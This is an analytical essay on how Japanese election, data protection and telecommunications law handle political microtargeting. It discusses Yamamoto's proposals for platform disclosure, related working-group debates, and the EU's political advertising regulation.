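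The 2026 amendment to the law on constitutional referendums does not deal with targeting either. Its before-and-after text shows that it makes it easier to appoint witnesses at polling stations and counts, and lets the official body that explains a proposed amendment broadcast on FM radio. In 2021 the Diet told the government to consider limits on paid online adverts and campaign funds within about three years, but the 2026 text leaves both for later consideration. The gap is wider for referendums than for elections because the ban on paid online campaign adverts does not cover referendums, so anyone with money could buy targeted adverts urging people to vote yes or no.

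### Personal data

Data protection law might restrict some targeting that election law does not, because campaigns need data about voters to target them. Under the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, a business needs consent to acquire certain sensitive information, including a person's race, medical history or creed. The regulator reads "creed" as covering thought as well as religion, which should include political convictions. But the regulator excludes information that only hints at a sensitive trait, such as a record of buying books about religion. By the same reasoning, a person's own statement of their political beliefs is sensitive, but the pages they have liked on Facebook probably are not.

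Microtargeting depends on inferring people's political beliefs from their likes. Lawyers disagree about whether a company that does this has "acquired" sensitive information. If it has not, it can make the inference without consent.

When political organisations handle personal information for political activity, they are also exempt from the duties that the act places on businesses. The regulator does not use its powers against businesses that supply them with information for that purpose. There is a good reason for the exemption, since few people would want a government agency inspecting the opposition's files on its supporters, but it leaves voters with little protection against profiling by parties. It may also explain why the 2013 guidelines describe buying and selling address lists without people's knowledge as contrary to the "spirit" of the law rather than as a breach.

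Japan has tightened the rules on browsing data twice since 2020. The lawyer Ryoji Mori explains both changes in *外部送信に関する規制と消費者問題のドグマ* ("Rules on Sending Data Out and the Dogmas of Consumer Problems"), slides published by the Cabinet Office. The first change followed a scandal over Rikunabi, a job site for students. Its operator, Recruit Career, had sold employers scores predicting which applicants would turn down an offer. In the first version of the service, Recruit Career worked from browsing histories attached to cookies, the identifiers that websites store in a browser. It did not know the students' names, but the employers did and could match each score to a person.

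A 2020 amendment addressed this trick by requiring a company that passes on such data to check that the people concerned have consented, if it expects the recipient to link the data to named individuals. Mori notes that the same databases could be used to find out which policies matter most to a person when voting. However, the rule applies only when data are transferred. A political party that pays a platform to find an audience need not receive any data, because the platform selects the audience itself.

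The second change, a 2022 amendment to the Telecommunications Business Act, applies earlier, when the data first leave the user's device. When someone opens a sports page, hidden code on the page can make their browser contact an advertising company's server, which gives the browser a cookie and records the visit. If the company has code on hundreds of other sites, it can recognise the same cookie on each of them and assemble a history of what that person reads. Since 2023, many websites and apps have had to tell users, or at least publish, what information they send out in this way, to whom and for what purpose. They are exempt if the information is essential to the service, if the user has consented, or if they offer an opt-out that the user has not used.

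Mori presents the Cambridge Analytica affair as part of the background to this amendment, and largely accepts Wylie's account of it without question. Yamamoto focuses more on how the amendment was weakened. In his February 2024 lectures, he says a plan to require consent in every case was almost settled. Then the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, and the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan, whose members include Google, Facebook and Amazon, protested and lobbied politicians. The final version allowed notice or publication instead, and still covered only a narrow range of businesses. He acknowledges that accounts of the episode differ, but thinks the same is likely to happen if Japan tries to regulate platforms along European lines.

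Broadly, the industry objected that the plan would duplicate the personal information law and extend a statute for telecoms companies to ordinary online services. It also had a practical argument against requiring consent, since people click through requests without reading them. Even Mori, who wants stronger protection, warns that consent under the 2020 rule will often be invalid. But a consent rule would have let users refuse, whereas the notice rule only requires a website to publish a notice, even if it gives users no way to refuse.

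### Yuasa and Nagasako

Two other Japanese writers have considered how the law should respond to digital gerrymandering, and both approach the question differently from Yamamoto. In *理念・原理・制度とサイバーセキュリティ法制* ("Ideas, Principles, Institutions and Cybersecurity Law"), Harumichi Yuasa (2018) doubts that the law should rely on individual rights to deal with it. Swaying voters while they are making up their minds does not stop them from voting, so it is hard to identify the right that each voter has lost, and harder to say what a court should do about it. Lawyers could interpret the right to vote broadly enough to cover such cases, but Yuasa notes other scholars' warning that the right becomes too broad if it absorbs every principle of fair elections.

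He would rather protect the integrity of the election as an institution, meaning that the whole process, from campaign to count, works properly and gives no group excessive influence. This approach suits digital gerrymandering better than Yamamoto's appeal to self-determination does. A supporter who votes after seeing a reminder and an opponent who stays at home after seeing nothing have both done what they wanted, but the result is less fair. Yamamoto's approach is stronger for feeds that narrow what a person reads, because they can wrong that person even when no election is near.

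Yuasa thinks only regulation of social media would have much effect on how opinion forms, but that applying the Election Act's restrictions directly to social media could suppress free expression. He therefore recommends starting with co-regulation, in which companies design their own measures and the state requires, checks or encourages them. The platform duty in the 2026 act is roughly a form of co-regulation.

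Yamamoto's 2024 lectures propose no amendment to the Election Act, but Tomoko Nagasako, whose concern is foreign interference, redrafts parts of the law. Her first proposal is to ban campaigning by foreigners, which the Act allows. She concedes that the ban would be hard to enforce against people abroad and that critics may see it as an attack on foreign residents' free speech. The ban would also not stop a Japanese party from targeting Japanese voters.

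At present a candidate or party can ask a platform to remove a defamatory post about a candidate, and the platform can do so without liability if the post's author does not object within two days. Nagasako's second proposal is to let approved fact-checking organisations also make the request, because candidates have little time during a campaign to search for falsehoods. This might help with public posts, but it would help less with targeted adverts, which the fact-checkers might never see.

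The third proposal bears most directly on microtargeting. Nagasako would widen the definition of e-mail to include private messages on social media, so that parties would need consent for those as well. She has doubts about it herself, since the distinction between e-mail and websites already seemed out of date in 2019. It would also have a serious drawback. The e-mail rules allow only candidates and parties to send campaign mail, so a voter who urged a friend on LINE to support a candidate would be breaking the law. The 2026 act instead removes the inconsistency by allowing e-mail to be used as freely as private messages.

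## What does he propose, and what are the objections?

Yamamoto aims his remedies more at platforms and their users than at political parties. He set them out most fully in his February 2024 lectures, where his one firm demand is that the law should make platforms disclose more. He does not ask there for a ban on political microtargeting. His goal is "informational health", as he and the computational social scientist Fujio Toriumi called it in a 2022 book. He defines people in good informational health as those who take in a balanced range of information and pay attention to whether it is genuine and safe. This gives them some immunity to falsehood and leaves them free to pursue happiness as they see it.

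### From the constitution to the classroom

Yamamoto's most binding idea is a constitutional right of informational self-determination, which would let people decide how far others may share and use information about them. In 2021 he called for a debate on adding this right to the constitution, and that year he also warned against excessive regulation. Germany's Constitutional Court recognised such a right in 1983, when it struck down parts of a census law. Japan's Supreme Court has been more cautious. In 2008 it accepted that Article 13 of the constitution protects people from having their personal information disclosed to third parties without good reason, but it upheld the national network of residents' records that the plaintiffs had challenged.

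Protection against disclosure does little about microtargeting, which can be done without passing on any data. A right over how others use the data would cover more. But a constitution mainly binds the state, so the Diet would still have to pass a law to bind platforms and parties, and it could pass most such laws under the current constitution. A broad right could also do harm by restricting the lists local parties keep of their supporters and the files reporters keep on politicians. Any amendment would need a two-thirds vote in each house and then a referendum.

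Yamamoto bases his case for an ordinary disclosure law on competition. He argues that platforms with real rivals could compete on how well they look after their users' informational health. But users cannot reward efforts they do not know about, so he says the law should at least require platforms to disclose what they are doing.

This is hard to reconcile with his first lecture, where he names network effects as one source of the platforms' power. A service becomes more valuable as more people use it, so someone who dislikes its feed may stay because their friends are there. What the platform has to disclose also matters, because it could publish a long account of its media literacy programmes without identifying a single political advert. For microtargeting, the useful disclosure is a public archive showing each advert, who paid for it and which groups the buyer targeted.

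He suggests lighter methods for everything beyond disclosure, and says more debate is needed on how much to put into law. One possibility, taken from the EU's Digital Services Act, is to let each platform choose its own measures and have outsiders audit the results. Another is co-regulation, which Yuasa also recommends as a starting point.

Yamamoto wants an "architecture" that lets users bind themselves in advance, as Odysseus did when he had himself tied to the mast. He says the economist Glen Weyl calls platforms that depend on attention "Siren servers". Among the rules Yamamoto cites, the closest to such an architecture is the EU's requirement that the largest platforms offer recommendations that do not depend on profiling. A user could switch to these before an election instead of having to resist each tempting post. In the discussion after the lecture, a participant identified only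 as a philosophy researcher doubted that the comparison fits, saying that most of us are more like Odysseus's crew, and that we are sometimes the Sirens, since users also produce what distracts other users.

Education is the least binding remedy Yamamoto proposes. He borrows from *shokuiku*, Japan's programme of teaching people to eat well, and from a 2004 paper on it by Michiko Morita of the National Diet Library. Morita listed the problems that had led to the programme, including unbalanced diets, people eating alone, distrust of food safety, and a flood of claims about good and bad foods. Yamamoto suggests rereading the list with "information" in place of "food". He credits food education with making people feel slightly guilty about eating instant noodles every day. His students, by contrast, often remember that they read an article online but have no idea who published it.

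He also mentions "prebunking", which shows people the tricks behind false stories before they encounter them. This works better against crude deception, such as a doctored chart, which voters can learn to spot, than against microtargeting, because training can't show voters that their neighbours received a different promise.

### The panel that LINE Yahoo convened

Five weeks after the lectures, a panel chaired by Yamamoto published its final report on democracy in the digital age. The platform company Z Holdings, now LINE Yahoo, had set up the panel in January 2021, and its members included journalists, a lawyer and a former head of the Tokyo police. The report is a collective document, so its conclusions are not necessarily his.

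The panel defined democracy as reaching agreement through discussion based on shared facts, and treated elections mainly as something to defend against foreign governments. Its guest speaker on elections, the Keio political scientist Motohiro Tsuchiya, described Russian interference in the United States in 2016 and Chinese influence operations in Taiwan. Some Chinese efforts were clumsy, such as false messages that reached Taiwanese LINE users in mainland China's simplified characters, which people in Taiwan do not use. Tsuchiya warned that the senders might care more about volume than polish.

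Targeted campaigning came up in a different session, on how data and algorithms affect decisions. Eijiro Mizutani told the panel about Cambridge Analytica and Project Alamo, the Trump campaign's digital operation in 2016. Project Alamo scored voters by how persuadable they seemed, based partly on whether they had bought an American car.

None of this led the panel to recommend anything on political advertising. It did not ask LINE Yahoo to archive political adverts, name their buyers or limit how those buyers choose an audience. On transparency, it wanted platforms to adopt guidelines on giving information to the government and to publish reports on how they apply them. It also wanted users to be able to judge who is behind a post, through verified senders, labels on AI-generated material, and a visible distinction between news organisations and everyone else. Other recommendations covered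 fact-checking, staff exchanges with government on cyber security, and paying publishers by a better measure than page views.

The panel criticised the business model and recorded a view among its members that some regulation of platforms was necessary, because individual users cannot overcome the weaknesses that the attention economy exploits. But it recommended voluntary action by companies, whereas Yamamoto had just told his audience that the law should compel disclosure. The difference may only reflect the panel's task of advising platforms. Still, a company that sells advertising had chosen the panel's subject and members, so the panel's silence on political adverts is poor evidence that they need no attention.

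### The ministry's working group

The communications ministry's working group, which Yamamoto also led, came closer to the problem. It spent much of spring 2024 on fraudulent adverts that used celebrities' faces without permission. Tatsuya Kurosaka, a member of the ministry's parent study group, had noticed that adverts misusing the name of the entrepreneur Yusaku Maezawa never reached the three women and girls in his family. The working group's issues paper records that he suspected the swindlers were targeting middle-aged men. Without an archive, ordinary people can do little more than compare screens at home to see who is being targeted.

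By 30 May the group had four possible measures for targeted adverts, which its secretariat set out in a summary of the discussions:

- platforms would publish the main criteria that decide who sees an advert;
- they would keep a public database of past adverts, with the number of views in each target group;
- users could change the criteria applied to them;
- platforms could not use profiling to aim adverts at vulnerable people, such as children.

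The group had not decided whether any of these should be compulsory. The 2026 amendments to Japanese law contain none of them.

The database attracted the most support. Kento Yamamoto, another constitutional scholar, called it very important and observed that nobody had opposed it. The lawyer Ryoji Mori wanted to go further and make platforms publish every category they use to sort people, particularly for political adverts. He worried less about age and address than about psychological categories, such as people who believe whatever influencers tell them or who resent foreign residents. That priority is sensible if the fear is manipulation, but an archive that left out ordinary categories would miss the three incompatible promises described earlier, which would need only age and one political concern.

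Tatsuhiko Yamamoto said that targeting was not bad in itself, and that the group should accept its uses, identify its risks and ask for transparency. He also wanted a proportionate response, quoting a German legal saying about not using cannon to shoot sparrows. According to the minutes, when Mizutani pointed out on 22 May how little anyone knew about how platforms vet adverts, Yamamoto suggested that finding out should probably come before new duties.

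### What happened in Europe

The EU already has rules on labels, archives and targeting. The Digital Services Act covers online adverts of every kind, and Regulation 2024/900 adds stricter rules for political ones. The regulation defines political advertising to include messages from parties and candidates, as well as messages from anyone that are designed to influence a vote or legislation.

| | Digital Services Act | Regulation 2024/900 |
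|---|---|---|
| Label | That it is an advert, who is behind it, who paid, and the main targeting criteria | Also that it is political, which vote or law it concerns, and whether it is targeted, with a notice giving the sums spent |
| Archive | The largest platforms publish adverts while they run and for one year afterwards | A European archive keeps online political adverts for seven years |
| Targeting | No profiling based on sensitive data such as political opinions, and no profiling of children | Personal data must come from the voter, who must separately and explicitly consent to its use for political adverts |

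Under these rules, a party could not do what Cambridge Analytica did, because the company used data about users' friends who had not consented. The three promises would be harder to keep separate, since rivals could find them all in the archive. The selective reminder to vote in Yamamoto's example would largely not appear in an advert archive, because a platform's own reminder is not a paid advert. The Digital Services Act addresses that danger less directly, by requiring the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services pose to elections.

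Most of the EU's political advertising regulation began to apply on 10 October 2025. By then Google and Meta, the two largest sellers of online adverts, had decided to stop carrying political adverts in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024, objecting that the regulation's definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale and that official guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. Meta said in July 2025 that it would end political, electoral and social issue adverts there in early October, complaining of legal uncertainty and the limits on targeting. Parties and their supporters could still post on both companies' services without paying.

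The result is a poor test of whether disclosure works, since the two companies whose political adverts most needed disclosing stopped selling them. It also does not show that disclosure drives platforms away, because both companies had run public archives of these adverts for years and kept selling them in the EU after the Digital Services Act made archives compulsory in 2023. The new regulation added the consent rule, the broad definition and fines of up to 6 per cent of annual turnover, any of which could explain the withdrawal better than the archive does. If Japan wanted disclosure without losing the adverts, it could start with a narrow definition and leave consent for later, though the companies might still decide that a smaller market was not worth the trouble.

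It is hard to say whether voters are better off. Paid microtargeting on the two companies' services should have fallen sharply, if the companies enforce their bans. But a new party can no longer buy ads there to reach people who have never heard of it, and campaigns have more reason to rely on unpaid posts, which reach people through the feeds Yamamoto worries about most.

He had previously described platforms using the threat of withdrawal. When Australia was preparing a law in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Google hinted that it would leave the country and Facebook temporarily removed news from its service. The government then changed the bill to suit them. The EU did not give way before its own deadline, and the platforms withdrew the adverts there.

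### Who decides what is balanced?

An unnamed information law researcher in the booklet's discussion found the comparison with food attractive but doubted that it could work. Scientists can more or less agree on a balanced diet, but nobody could settle what a balanced intake of political opinion is or who should have the authority to define it.

The booklet records no direct reply from Yamamoto, but he came close to giving one when the ministry's working group discussed how to steer advertising money towards good media. He warned that it would be extremely dangerous for the government to help set a standard for separating good outlets from bad. He preferred to leave platforms some autonomy, make them publish their criteria and let the market judge. On this view, the law ensures that people are informed and leaves the choice of media to them.

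That answers the objection for an advert archive, because nobody has to decide which adverts are healthy. It is less convincing for informational health as a whole. If platforms are to compete on it, someone must choose what to measure, and a score for the "diversity" of a feed would depend on a view about which opinions deserve a place in it. The LINE Yahoo panel faced the same difficulty when it asked platforms to mark out reliable senders. It suggested leaving certification to a third party, which would still have to decide which senders are reliable.

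### Can the state be trusted?

Yamamoto raises this objection himself. He compares the state to Leviathan and the platforms to Behemoth, the sea and land monsters of the Bible, and asks whether the state is really so trustworthy. A state that fully controlled its platforms would remove a check on itself. Platforms suspended Donald Trump's accounts after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, while he was still president, and they can help the opposition under military governments in South-East Asia.

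For this reason he hesitates between two models. One is Europe's, which wants to take political power away from platforms, as France once took it from the church. The other is a "concordat", named after the treaties between medieval rulers and the papacy, in which the state negotiates with platforms more or less as equals. He leans towards the concordat without committing to it, and would add democratic controls. Japan's constitution requires the cabinet to report on foreign relations to the Diet, and he thinks the cabinet should report its agreements with platforms in the same way. He also points out that Japan has no equivalent of the American law that makes lobbyists disclose their work.

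These safeguards deal with secret bargains, but they would do less about a government that openly used its powers against hostile media. In the working group, Yamamoto distinguished government action that reduces the risk of censorship from action that creates it. A duty to publish all political adverts is mostly the first kind, because the opposition sees the same archive as the government. Removing false posts at a ministry's request is much closer to the second.

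### Does disclosure restrict free speech?

Masahiro Sogabe, a constitutional scholar at Kyoto University and the working group's deputy chair, argued for caution. Constitutional lawyers accept more regulation of commercial adverts than of political ones, and they generally want strong protection for political speech, including anonymous speech. Sogabe explained this difference by saying that a false advert for a medicine can injure its buyers, while a mistaken political opinion does not necessarily injure anyone. He acknowledged that Yamamoto's work questions whether political speech is still so harmless, but he wanted the group to think harder before imposing special duties on political adverts.

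Mori answered him that an advertiser who shows a political message only to selected people, perhaps because they are easily swayed, has chosen to keep it from everyone else, so making it public is not an unfair restriction. This is a good argument for disclosing the advert and its audience, because publication adds to what people can read and silences nobody. The argument is weaker for disclosing the buyer's name. A party has no good claim to anonymity, but an employee who pays a small sum to criticise a powerful local company may have one. A law could require every advert and its targeting to be published, but require buyers to be named only if they are parties, candidates or large spenders.

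Yamamoto did not settle the point. In an earlier discussion of false information, he said that political opinion is at the core of free expression, that fair elections are also an important public interest, and that the balance between them is what matters.

### Who would read the disclosures?

Sogabe's other objection was that, in practice, most people keep the default settings and would never open a list of targeting criteria. Transparency relies on users to judge for themselves, but the people who most need protection find this hardest. If the aim is to protect them, he said, the logical remedy is a ban.

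Yamamoto conceded that many users would ignore the information, but said experts and consumer groups could study it and explain it to everyone else. He also saw some value in having a choice even if few people use it. He said the group did not have to choose between transparency and prohibition. The law could forbid targeting that exploits people's weaknesses and may do real harm, and rely on outside scrutiny for the rest.

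His reply depends on having groups able to do the work. Mori had already told the meeting that Japan is short of them, whereas the EU has well-established consumer and privacy organisations. In elections, however, rival parties and reporters also have a strong motive to search adverts for contradictory promises. Disclosure may therefore work better for political adverts than for most others, even if hardly any voters look at the archive themselves. It would have to be quick, because Japanese campaigns are so short that an annual report would arrive long after the count.
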